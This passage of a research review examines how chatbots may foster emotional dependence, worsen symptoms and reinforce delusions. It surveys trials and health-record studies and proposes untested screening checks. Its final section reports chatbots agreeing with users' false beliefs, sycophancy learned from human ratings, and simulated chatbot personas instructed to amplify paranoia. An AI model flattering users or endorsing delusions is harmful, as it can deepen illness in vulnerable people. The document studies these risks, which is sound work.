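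The researchers adapted part of a scale on emotional dependence between people. It covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, with scores from 1 to 5. A second scale, written for ChatGPT, covers problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that damages other parts of a person's life. The distinction is useful because someone can miss a chatbot badly and still function well at work.

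Average dependence was low, at 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week. Allowing for time spent with the chatbot, people who used the neutral voice ended 0.07 points less dependent than those who typed, and people who used the expressive voice 0.11 points less. People assigned personal topics ended 0.06 points less dependent than those who could talk about anything. These differences are very small.

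Adjusting for time also makes the results for voice hard to interpret. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.35 minutes for those who typed. If the voice kept people talking, and longer conversations increase dependence, comparing people who talked for the same amount of time removes part of the effect that the trial should measure.

The result that has attracted most concern is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up more dependent on it, with more problematic use. They were also lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers assigned only the type of conversation, and participants decided how long to continue beyond five minutes. Long conversations may make people dependent, people who are becoming dependent may talk for longer, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both.

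Fang and colleagues took earlier scores into account, but this helps only partly because they first measured dependence after a week of use. Any dependence that developed in that week became part of the starting score. They also acknowledge that they had no group without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one at all makes people lonelier. Average use was only 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to a companion character for four hours a night.

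Among heavier users, those with impersonal topics became more dependent than those who could talk about anything. A company that checked only users who discuss their feelings might therefore miss some of the people who can no longer make a decision without asking the chatbot.

### Warmer chatbots, and two weeks without one

A trial with real people now gives some support to Weilnhammer and colleagues' worry that a more empathetic chatbot could make users more dependent. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of one language model to make it friendlier or more distant by a set amount. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly assigned version for five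 to ten minutes every weekday.

People who used the friendlier versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They were also more interested in future AI companionship. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment, and the friendliest put some people off. Over time, people found the friendly versions less engaging. The researchers compare this to addiction, in which a person can want something more while liking it less.

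The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern, but they put everyone into one of four groups according to how their ratings changed, and ordinary fluctuation in the ratings would put some people in this one. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a distant one, about one more showed the pattern. But friendliness made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing over the month, so the trial is stronger evidence of attachment than of harm.

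In the strongest trial from 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses so that people couldn't switch to another chatbot in that browser. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

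Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, a small effect of about 0.10 standard deviations. The group also saw people in person more often. In 7.7% of written answers, participants described turning to other people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. This is good evidence for one half of the definition of dependence, that a chatbot can displace contact with people. This can happen even when people don't use the chatbot as a friend.

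The trial is much weaker evidence on whether people find it hard to stop. To take part, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and the most dependent users would presumably have refused. Participants also knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group.

Findings from companion apps are similar but less certain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. But all three measurements came from that second survey, so some of these people may have lost touch with friends first and turned to the chatbot afterwards.

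### What users can report and what logs record

Four signs follow fairly directly from the definition of dependence. A company can't fully see any of them in its logs, which record when people used the chatbot and what they typed.

| Sign | What only the user can report | What may appear in logs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts to cut down | Having decided to stop, and why it failed | A deleted account reopened days later, or a time limit switched off |
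| Distress when access ends | How bad it felt, and for how long | A burst of upset messages after an outage |
| Displaced relationships | Calls not made and invitations refused | Remarks about cancelled plans |
| Less confidence in coping | Feeling unable to manage alone | The same request for reassurance many times a day |

Sometimes the text is explicit. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a participant who was sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". A program could find such a message, but it couldn't tell whether the chatbot had displaced this person's friends or the person already lacked people to talk to. Many dependent users will also never write anything like this.

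Self-reports can also be unreliable. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial, the 14-day group reported less AI use than the other group. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, however, use did not differ significantly between the groups. The records varied so much that the analysis could have missed a real difference, but people may also have believed, or wanted to believe, that they had changed.

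Counting messages, which every company can do without asking users anything, measures how much people use a chatbot but not what the use does to them. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up, but people who had held their accounts for longer did. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey in which frequent users were more attached to their chatbots, and the more attached users had both higher wellbeing and a less clear sense of who they were, so a high message count could accompany either.

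Habit alone isn't a good sign of harm either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted to an AI companion every day or played word games. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games, which few people would think to check for harm, had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

A count is still useful for deciding who should get a questionnaire. For example, it makes sense to send one to a user whose nightly conversations have grown from ten minutes to two hours, as long as the growth itself isn't treated as a positive result.

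### When a company changes or withdraws a chatbot

Doctors use the term "discontinuation effects" for symptoms that can occur after a patient stops taking a drug. The idea extends to chatbots, which companies often change or withdraw at times users didn't choose. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users wrote as if they had lost a friend. So many objected that OpenAI soon brought the older model back for paying customers.

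A person can feel worse after losing a chatbot without having been dependent on it. If a lonely man becomes lonely again, the chatbot may have been helping, just as pain can return when someone stops taking a painkiller that worked. He may also grieve for it and recover within a few weeks. It would be more worrying if he could cope with bad evenings before he had the chatbot and now can't. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how he was doing before he started using it.

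The direct evidence is limited to mild, planned endings. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Of those offered the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, 44% took it. Among those who said goodbye to the most distant version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, two weeks without AI didn't significantly change participants' emotional state, but they had volunteered, were being paid, and knew when they could use AI again. Neither trial covers people who lose a chatbot companion without warning.

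The comparison with badly ended therapy is a proposal based more on analogy than on data. A therapist who moves away without telling her patients has treated them badly, even if every session was excellent. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should prepare patients for the end of therapy where they can and suggest other providers if appropriate. A chatbot's maker could do something similar by giving notice, letting people keep their conversations, and telling them where else to find support. The result for the most distant version is weak evidence that the way an ending is handled matters.

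The analogy with therapy is weaker in other respects. A therapist knows which patients will take her leaving hardest, while a company may be withdrawing a model from millions of people it doesn't know. Therapy also has no close equivalent to an update that keeps the chatbot's name but changes its personality. And McCord found no support for her equally plausible idea that losing their counsellors had hurt the Cambridge-Somerville boys.

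A company that plans to retire a model could test the idea cheaply. It could withdraw the model from randomly chosen users a month earlier than from the rest, give everyone the same amount of notice, and ask both groups about mood, sleep and contact with other people. Any difference during that month would be a discontinuation effect. Randomly assigning users long or short notice would show whether preparation helps.

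### A sample check for dependence

The check below is an illustration. Its questions and thresholds are guesses that nobody has tested.

Adults who use a chatbot for emotional support, and who agree to take part, answer four questions every four weeks. They rate each statement from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very much) for the past four weeks:

1. I tried to use the chatbot less and didn't manage it.
2. I was upset when I couldn't use it.
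3. I had less contact with other people than I wanted.
4. I couldn't calm down or make a decision without asking the chatbot.

Questions 1 and 2 cover whether use is hard to reduce, and questions 3 and 4 cover what it may be displacing. A result is positive if, in two rounds in a row, someone scores at least 2 on question 1 or 2 and at least 2 on question 3 or 4. For each score of 2 or more, the person says what they think caused it, but their answer doesn't change the result.

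After a positive result, a clinician calls the user within a week. They might agree on evenings without the chatbot, or on one friend to call before turning to the chatbot. The company stops sending the user messages inviting them back, but it doesn't cut off access, because a sudden ending could also do harm.

Two invented users show how the check differs from a message count. The first is a retired teacher with social anxiety who talks to a chatbot for 90 minutes a day. He uses it to rehearse phone calls, which he then makes, and he has joined a choir. The second is a nurse who uses a chatbot for 20 minutes on Sunday evenings. She describes that week's arguments with her partner, and the chatbot usually takes her side. She no longer discusses the arguments with her partner or her sister, and she puts off decisions until Sunday. Both give the same answers in two rounds:

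| | Teacher | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the chatbot per week | 10.5 hours | 20 minutes |
| 1. Couldn't cut down | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Upset without it | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Less contact than wanted | 0 | 2 |
| 4. Couldn't cope without asking | 1 | 3 |
| Result of the check | Negative | Positive |
| Result of a limit of one hour a day | Positive | Negative |

The teacher scores 2 because he was upset when an outage spoiled his routine, but nothing suggests that the chatbot is replacing his friends or his own judgement. The second question flags the nurse, but a check that relied on failed attempts to cut down would have missed her because she has never tried.

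The questions could still miss her dependence. If she were happy with her Sundays and thought her sister gave bad advice anyway, she might answer 0 to the last two. Geurtzen and colleagues' idea that people come to undervalue other help predicts this kind of answer. With her permission, the clinician could ask her sister the third question.

The check will also flag some people whom the chatbot isn't harming. A housebound man with no family nearby might score 4 for lack of contact and 3 for being upset during an outage, because the chatbot is the only company he has. Persuading him to use it less would be cruel. But he would probably welcome the call, and a clinician who learned how he lived could try to find him some visitors.

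Two rounds are enough to rule out one bad week as the cause of a new user's high scores, but not the early reliance that may help people in therapy. If the scores are high but falling, the clinician could reasonably wait for a third round before suggesting any change.

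## 2025 to 2026: checking for worsening symptoms

People who benefit from therapy often feel worse at some point during treatment, sometimes as the therapist intended. A check for worsening symptoms has to catch lasting declines without flagging every difficult week.

### Expected discomfort and lasting decline

Suppose a man is so afraid of lifts that he has turned down a job on the ninth floor. In exposure therapy, he agrees to ride a lift every day for two weeks. His anxiety rises from 3 to 9 out of 10 on the first ride and is back at 3 an hour later. By the tenth ride it peaks at 5, and he takes the job. A second man starts the same exercise, but his anxiety stays at 7 between rides. After a month he is sleeping badly and has begun to avoid shops and trains as well. The two men might have given identical answers to a questionnaire on the evening of the first ride.

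The clearest difference between them is timing. The first man's anxiety rose during the exercise, fell within an hour and peaked lower with practice. The size of the rise also matters, because a therapist can say beforehand roughly how bad a lift ride will feel, and a much stronger reaction is a reason to pause and reconsider. The purpose of the distress matters too. The first man's anxiety was part of learning that he could use a lift, and he ended up doing more of what he wanted, while the second man does less. Both men knew what the exercise involved and had agreed to it.

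Consent doesn't make a lasting decline acceptable, and a short reaction can still be dangerous if it includes suicidal thoughts. But consent is especially useful for judging chatbots. If a general assistant starts asking a user about her childhood and she is upset for days, its maker could later claim that the distress was therapeutic. That claim would be reasonable only if the record shows that she agreed beforehand to an upsetting exercise.

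In *Proof-of-concept for a randomized factorial design strategy*, a trial of online support for cancer survivors, two of 36 participants reported an adverse event. Exposure exercises temporarily worsened one participant's mood. The other felt failure and despair because they couldn't engage with the treatment. The count doesn't distinguish between these events, although only the first looks like an expected effect of the method.

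A numerical threshold can help, but here too it may miss people who start out very ill. *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotional awareness and expression therapy (I-EAET)* counted a rise of at least 50% on a scale of physical symptoms as an adverse event. The scale has a maximum of 30, so a patient who starts at 4 reaches the threshold with a two-point rise, but one who starts at 21 can't reach it at all. The trial partly made up for this by also counting anyone who reported a substantial worsening or an increase in suicidality.

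### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on a language model is Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues' *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). It tested Therabot, a language model fine-tuned on mental health dialogues curated by experts. The 210 participants were adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to get access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

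National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review, reports that depression, anxiety and concerns about weight improved more with Therabot than in the control group. After four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the control group. After eight weeks, scores had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. However, participants knew which group they were in, and about 27% of them were already receiving other treatment.

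Averages like these can hide people who got much worse. The changes in PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points in each group. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly 2% of the Therabot group and 7% of the control group would have worsened in the first four weeks by more than 6.1 points, the threshold for reliable deterioration in the earlier example. But a bell curve is a poor guide to rare outcomes. If the chatbot had badly hurt two or three people, the average and standard deviation would hardly change, so finding them would require checking individual scores.

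The trial's safety record comes mostly from staff who read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. That rate is low, but it includes only the mistakes that staff recognised.

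Neither number measures how many people Therabot harmed. A user who mentions suicide may have had such thoughts for years, and a correction shows that Therabot made a mistake, not that anyone acted on it. The control group also has no comparable number, because its participants had no chatbot conversations for staff to read.

The trial therefore tested a chatbot that people were monitoring, and its results may not apply to the same chatbot without monitoring. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) says the United States has on average one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety. A waiting list is therefore a realistic comparison, since many people's alternative to a chatbot is no treatment. But this shortage also means there may be too few trained people to read every reply once millions use the chatbot.

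### The trials of 2026

At least two trials published in 2026 gave the NEQ to people who had used a language model in treatment. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, the model only wrote feedback. *Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in the therapist's role. It randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety to a CBT chatbot, a psychodynamic chatbot or a waiting list, with 34 in each group. (Psychodynamic therapists look for feelings and patterns that a person is unaware of.) Both chatbots ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and treatment lasted four weeks.

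Social anxiety fell in all three groups. Neither chatbot did significantly better than the waiting list at the end of treatment, although the psychodynamic one did a month later.

Of the 45 chatbot users who completed the NEQ, 76% reported at least one negative effect and 69% attributed at least one to the treatment. The most common was the resurfacing of unpleasant memories, which 47% attributed to the treatment, followed by an increase in unpleasant feelings (29%). Both may be part of the method in psychodynamic therapy. The researchers asked only once, after treatment, so the percentages don't show whether an effect lasted one evening or four weeks. They also have no NEQ results from the waiting-list group for comparison.

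One participant found it overwhelming that the app would reply no matter how much they wrote, and wanted it to set daily and weekly limits. This complaint doesn't match any NEQ item.

The trial would probably have missed a serious decline during treatment. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded people at high risk of suicide beforehand, but did not check participants' suicide risk again while they were using the chatbots. To protect privacy, the researchers encrypted the conversations on participants' devices, so nobody could review them. Users could flag an unsuitable reply for a psychologist to read. None did, but this is only weak evidence that the replies were suitable, because a user may not recognise a bad reply, or may like it.

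In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) monitored people more often. They randomly assigned 540 US adults to their own app, Limbic Care, or to a digital workbook with the same CBT content. Every week for six weeks, participants reported their depression, anxiety, sleep and daily functioning. They also reported whether they had experienced "any new adverse physical or mental health events", and clinical researchers read their descriptions. The study found no difference between the groups in adverse events, and no overall difference in anxiety or depression.

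The workbook is a better comparison than a waiting list for finding out what the chatbot itself adds. But the question about adverse events is weak, because somebody whose long-standing depression had deepened might answer no if nothing new had happened. About 15% of participants missed the survey in a typical week, and the researchers filled in the missing safety reports with statistical estimates. Those estimates will be too low if people skipped surveys because they were doing badly in ways their earlier answers didn't show.

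In some exploratory analyses, McFadyen and colleagues also left out nine people whose symptoms had changed by an extreme amount, reasoning that such changes were probably measurement error. This is a common way to keep a few odd scores from distorting an average. Anyone checking for harm should instead contact those nine people first.

Neither of these trials reports a deterioration rate for each group. Hlynsson and colleagues report how many people in each group responded or recovered, but not how many got worse. The analyses McFadyen and colleagues list compare average scores and adverse events. Both teams collected symptom scores every week, so counting the people who reliably worsened would have taken little extra work.

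*USleep*, a trial of audio features in a sleep app, is an example of such a report. It counted a rise of more than 5.4 points in sleep disturbance as reliable deterioration. In the control group, 1.0% of people deteriorated, compared with 0.9%, 3.1% and 4.7% in the groups using the three features. The highest rate represents only five people and the control rate only one, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but it shows which feature to watch in a larger trial.

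Counting adverse events cannot replace counting the participants who reliably deteriorated. In *Behavioural therapy for inter-episode bipolar symptoms*, eight of 12 participants reported a total of 35 adverse events, 20 of them concerning physical health. Only one participant reliably deteriorated, on one of six measures.

Other recent studies mostly describe their safeguards. According to EurekAlert!, the chatbot Kai, which Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues tested in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, alerts a 24-hour human support team when it detects acute distress. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that nobody needed a call. These alerts are essential for emergencies, but a person can become steadily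 more depressed for two months without typing anything that triggers one.

Much less is known about general assistants. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared people who used ChatGPT with people who used a therapy chatbot and people who only filled in questionnaires. They found no significant differences between the three groups, but the trial had 185 people in total, too few to detect an uncommon harm.

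### The Danish health records

People with severe mental illness are often excluded from chatbot trials, and health records are one way to learn what happens when they use chatbots. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, the Danish researchers Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of psychiatric services in a region of about 1.4 million people. The records covered 53,974 patients and 10.7 million clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

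They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note independently and discussed any disagreements. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot:

| Main problem | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorders | 5 |
| Mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression, anxiety, and others | Fewer than 5 each |

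The researchers withheld the exact numbers in the smaller categories, and all details of individual cases, to protect patients' identities. They defined potential harm broadly. For example, they included patients who had asked a chatbot about suicide methods, whether or not the answer had made them worse.

The notes also described apparently constructive uses by 32 patients, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 had used chatbots for practical tasks. Psychiatrists have more reason to write down something that seems to be making a patient ill, so the slightly higher count for harm doesn't show that harm is more common than benefit.

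The study can't show how common harm is. The 38 cases are 0.07% of the 53,974 patients, but nobody had routinely asked the patients about chatbots, and the search would have missed notes that named only another product. They are 30% of the 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbot use, but that group includes only patients whose use a clinician thought worth mentioning. In *AI and mental health*, Petrova (2026) quotes Østergaard as saying that the cases are only "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that there are more, but the records don't show how many.

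The study also cannot show that chatbots caused the harm, as the researchers stress. A patient who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because he is already ill, and nobody knows how he would have been without it. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) omits this caution. It describes a study of 54,000 patients that found chatbots "can worsen symptoms", but the evidence of possible harm comes from notes on 38 people.

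Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as saying that we now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That is sensible advice from a psychiatrist while better evidence is lacking. But the study's firmest practical lesson is that clinicians should ask patients about chatbots, because these records mention them only when somebody happened to bring them up.

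### A sample check for worsening

The check below combines symptom scores with changes in daily life. As with the check for dependence, nobody has tested it and its thresholds are guesses.

Adults who use a chatbot for emotional support, and who agree to take part, answer three sets of questions at the start and then every two weeks for six months:

1. **Symptoms.** They fill in the PHQ-9.
2. **Daily life.** They count the days in the past two weeks on which they slept badly, the days on which they missed work or another commitment, and the days on which they skipped meals or didn't wash.
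3. **Cause.** If anything has got worse, they say whether they blame the chatbot, other treatment, something else or a combination, or don't know.

They can also note in advance any exercise that they have agreed to do and expect to find upsetting.

A result is positive if a person's PHQ-9 score is at least seven points above their starting score in two rounds in a row. It is also positive if the score is at least five points higher in both rounds and one of the daily-life counts is at least four days higher in both. For people who start at 21 or above, whose scores have little room to rise, an increase of four days in any two of the counts is enough.

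After a positive result, a clinician calls within a week, asks what has been happening and, with permission, reads the recent conversations. The person's opinion about the cause helps the clinician but doesn't change the result. If the person reports any suicidal thoughts, the clinician calls the same day. *Feasibility and acceptability of therapist-guided, asynchronous, internet-delivered trauma-focused CBT for adolescents* used a similar rule, with a weekly question about suicidal thoughts and a same-day review by a clinician.

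The questions about daily life are meant to catch a decline that symptom scores and conversations can both miss. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) points out that chatbot users can lose sleep and withdraw from other people even when the conversation contains nothing overtly unsafe.

The gap is two weeks because the PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks. Someone who answered it every week would report the same bad week twice and could test positive because of it. The check runs for six months because benefits may fade. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 18 chatbot trials in which the benefits peaked at around eight weeks and were no longer substantial at a three-month follow-up. A check that stopped after eight weeks could end just before scores began to rise.

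Here is how three invented users would fare:

| | Student | Driver | Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 at start | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Week 2 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Week 4 | 16 | 13 | 17 |
| Week 6 | 9 | 15 | No answer |
| Week 8 | 7 | 16 | No answer |
| Days of bad sleep, in the same order | 2, 2, 7, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 8, –, – |
| Result | Negative | Positive | Unknown |

The student has one bad week. She had agreed to give a talk she was dreading, and it went badly. Her score rises by seven points and she sleeps poorly, but both are back to normal two weeks later. The check records the episode and her explanation but doesn't count it as a decline. If her score had stayed high, the check would have counted it as a decline, even though she had planned the talk.

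The driver gets worse by only one or two points at a time, so a check that kept resetting his baseline would never flag him. Compared with his starting score, he is six points worse in week 6 and seven points worse in week 8, with at least five more days of bad sleep both times. He thinks his night shifts are the cause, and he may be right, but he still gets a call because he needs help either way.

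His answer about the cause should nevertheless stay on record, because total scores alone can miss a difference between groups. *Usability, adherence and efficacy of coach-augmented dHealth cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia* found no significant difference between groups in total NEQ scores. But when the researchers counted only the effects that people blamed on what they had been given, a sleep app without a coach scored significantly higher than a newsletter. The app may have caused more trouble, or people may find an app easier to blame than a newsletter.

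Requiring two high scores in a row reduces the reliable change index's false alarms from one in 40 stable people to about one in 200. The rate would be one in 1,600 if false alarms were independent from round to round, but both rounds use the same starting score, so someone whose starting score was too low by chance will look worse every time. Averaging two starting scores would lower the rate.

### Users who stop answering

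The cook's result is "unknown" because we don't know why he stopped answering the questionnaires. He may feel better, have found a therapist or have got tired of them, but he may also be too depressed to answer or be in hospital. His last score was five points above his starting score, which is worrying, but even a low last score would not show how he is now.

If silence counted as recovery, a chatbot could score better by driving away the people it had upset. Dropout raises the same concern in trials. In Hlynsson and colleagues' trial, 29 of the 34 people on the waiting list completed the main questionnaire after four weeks, compared with 46 of the 68 who had a chatbot. Some of the missing chatbot users may have left because they felt worse.

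The reported rate of harm can depend heavily on how researchers treat missing answers. In *Feasibility study on a digital version of Good Psychiatric Management*, only 27 of the 78 people who started the programme completed the NEQ, and 25 of them reported a negative effect. That is 92.6% of those who answered, but 32.1% of those who started. The second figure is a lower bound, as the researchers say, because it assumes that none of the other 51 had negative effects.

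A company using the sample check should therefore report a range. Suppose 100 people start, 60 are still answering after six months, and three of those 60 have tested positive. The rate is 3% if none of the 40 missing people got worse and 43% if all of them did. The company can narrow the range by reaching some of the 40. At the start, it could ask each person for a phone number and the name of someone to contact if they stop answering. After two missed rounds, a clinician would call the cook, and then his contact if he didn't pick up.

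### Estimating mood from conversations

A company could avoid much of the missing data by having its chatbot estimate users' moods from what they type, so that nobody has to fill in a questionnaire. But researchers would have to test these estimates before using them in place of a validated scale, because the two use different evidence. The PHQ-9 covers the same nine symptoms for everyone, while the driver may talk to the chatbot about football and never mention his appetite. A chatbot that keeps asking about sadness will also collect more sad messages than one that doesn't. And the chatbot can't estimate the mood of someone who has stopped using it, such as the cook.

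To test whether a program can detect worsening symptoms from conversations alone, researchers could ask several hundred users to fill in the PHQ-9 every two weeks and compare their scores with the program's estimates. The program would have to track changes in each person, which is harder than distinguishing depressed users from well ones. If it always estimated 18 for a man who is usually very depressed and 4 for a woman who is usually well, its estimates could correlate highly with the real scores without ever showing that either person had got worse.

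It would also have to be precise. If its errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, a change would have to exceed about 8.3 points (1.96 × √2 × 3) to count as reliable, and the driver's seven-point decline would be too small.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a simulation in which 34.4% of conversations between popular character chatbots and simulated, emotionally vulnerable users led to deterioration on the PHQ-9 and a scale for psychotic symptoms. Researchers validated the PHQ-9 on people's answers about themselves, and that validation doesn't apply to scores for a simulated user or to a program's guesses about a real one.

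## 2025 to 2026: checking for reinforcement of delusional beliefs

A check based on symptom scores can miss a growing delusion because some delusions make people feel better. A man who becomes convinced that he has solved a famous problem in physics may score lower on a depression questionnaire than he has for years, and his score may not rise until after he has left his job to work on his theory.

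The American manual of psychiatric diagnoses defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition and mentions three kinds of delusion. People with persecutory delusions believe that others mean them harm, people with grandiose delusions believe they have special powers or importance, and people with erotomanic delusions believe that someone is in love with them.

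One message can't show that a belief is delusional, because the definition depends on how a person responds to evidence. To meet it, the man would have to hold on to his theory after a physicist had shown him the mistake. Many people without a mental illness do that too, so clinicians also look at how far a belief has taken over someone's life.

### Why the therapy questionnaires miss it

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) point out in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* that a patient may find a reply entirely appropriate because it reinforces what they already believe. Such a patient may well rate the chatbot as helpful.

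None of the three main therapy instruments would reliably catch this:

- **NEQ.** It has no item on false beliefs, and its items on worry and sleep might pick up a frightening persecutory delusion but not a grandiose one that the person enjoys.
- **INEP.** Patients can report that relationships with family and friends have got worse, which often happens when someone becomes deluded. But a deluded person may blame the family.
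- **UE-ATR.** This comes closest, because a therapist can list a delusion as a new symptom. The therapist has to recognise it as one, though, and a therapist who shares the belief won't, as recovered-memory therapy showed. With a chatbot, there may be no therapist to fill in the form.

All three omit the belief, how firmly the person held it at the start and holds it now, and what the therapist or chatbot said about it.

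Some evidence suggests that other people notice what users don't. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* compares 95 reports by users with 90 by relatives, partners and others. About 22% of the users' reports and 60% of the others described a loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised that they were ill or might be mistaken. Relatives may have been more likely to report the worst cases, so the gap probably overstates how much users fail to notice.

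### Measuring conviction, preoccupation and distress

Clinicians already have measures that could fill part of this gap. In the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales, which Gillian Haddock and colleagues published in 1999, an interviewer rates six features of a person's delusions from 0 to 4: how often the person thinks about them, for how long at a time, how sure the person is of them, how often they cause distress, how severe the distress is, and how much they disrupt daily life. For conviction, 2 means the person is less than half sure and 4 means the person is completely certain.

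The short version of the Peters Delusions Inventory, a self-report questionnaire, has 21 questions about unusual ideas, such as whether other people seem to drop hints about the respondent. Respondents rate each idea they report by how much it distresses them, how often they think about it and how strongly they believe it. When Emmanuelle Peters and colleagues tested the inventory, about a tenth of healthy adults reported more of these ideas than the average patient with delusions, but the patients were more distressed and preoccupied by their ideas and more convinced of them. A check that only counted strange statements would therefore flag many healthy people.

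These questions can work with someone who thinks nothing is wrong, because the person only has to say how sure they are of the belief, not whether it is false. But a suspicious person may hide the answer, and an interviewer has to know which belief to ask about. The measures also don't show what made the belief stronger.

### The proposed feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues propose that a chatbot and its user can strengthen a false belief between them. They call this "technological folie à deux", after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, though they don't claim that a chatbot really believes anything. The loop has four steps:

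1. A person mentions an unusual idea, and the chatbot agrees.
2. Agreement from a fluent, confident companion makes the person surer.
3. The person writes with more certainty. Those messages become part of the text from which the chatbot produces its next reply, so it agrees more strongly.
4. The person spends more time with the chatbot and less with people who might disagree, which leaves fewer chances for reality testing (checking a belief against outside evidence).

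The first step has the best support. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. In tests of particular models, many also gave replies that endorsed delusions.

The second step has the weakest evidence. Dohnány and colleagues cite research in which biased AI systems influenced people's judgements and a chatbot's tone influenced their mood, but these findings are far from showing that a chatbot can turn a suspicion into a delusion. They also note that people with psychosis tend to become confident on little evidence, which could make them easier to persuade.

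For the third step, they simulated 300 conversations about a worrying incident at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with different degrees of paranoia, and another played chatbots with six different personas, some instructed to reinforce paranoia. Paranoia in either the user or the chatbot increased paranoia in the other. This is reasonable evidence that a chatbot adapts to a paranoid user, but weak evidence about how a chatbot affects people, because a language model played the user.

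The fourth step is plausible, since people in Zhao and colleagues' trial saw others more often when they gave up AI for two weeks. But Dohnány and colleagues also point out that people with psychiatric diagnoses are lonelier on average, which may lead them to use chatbots more in the first place.

The Danish record study couldn't rule out the main alternative explanation, which is that people who are already becoming ill use chatbots more. Delusions also tend to incorporate whatever technology is around, so a delusion about a chatbot was not necessarily caused by the chatbot. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

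Both explanations may be true of the same person. An illness may begin for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and the chatbot's agreement may then make it worse or delay treatment. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the person believed before the heavy use began.

### The chat logs of 19 users

In March 2026, Moore and colleagues published the closest study so far of real conversations of this kind. They collected logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. Some responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, and over 121,000 of the messages came from one person's log.

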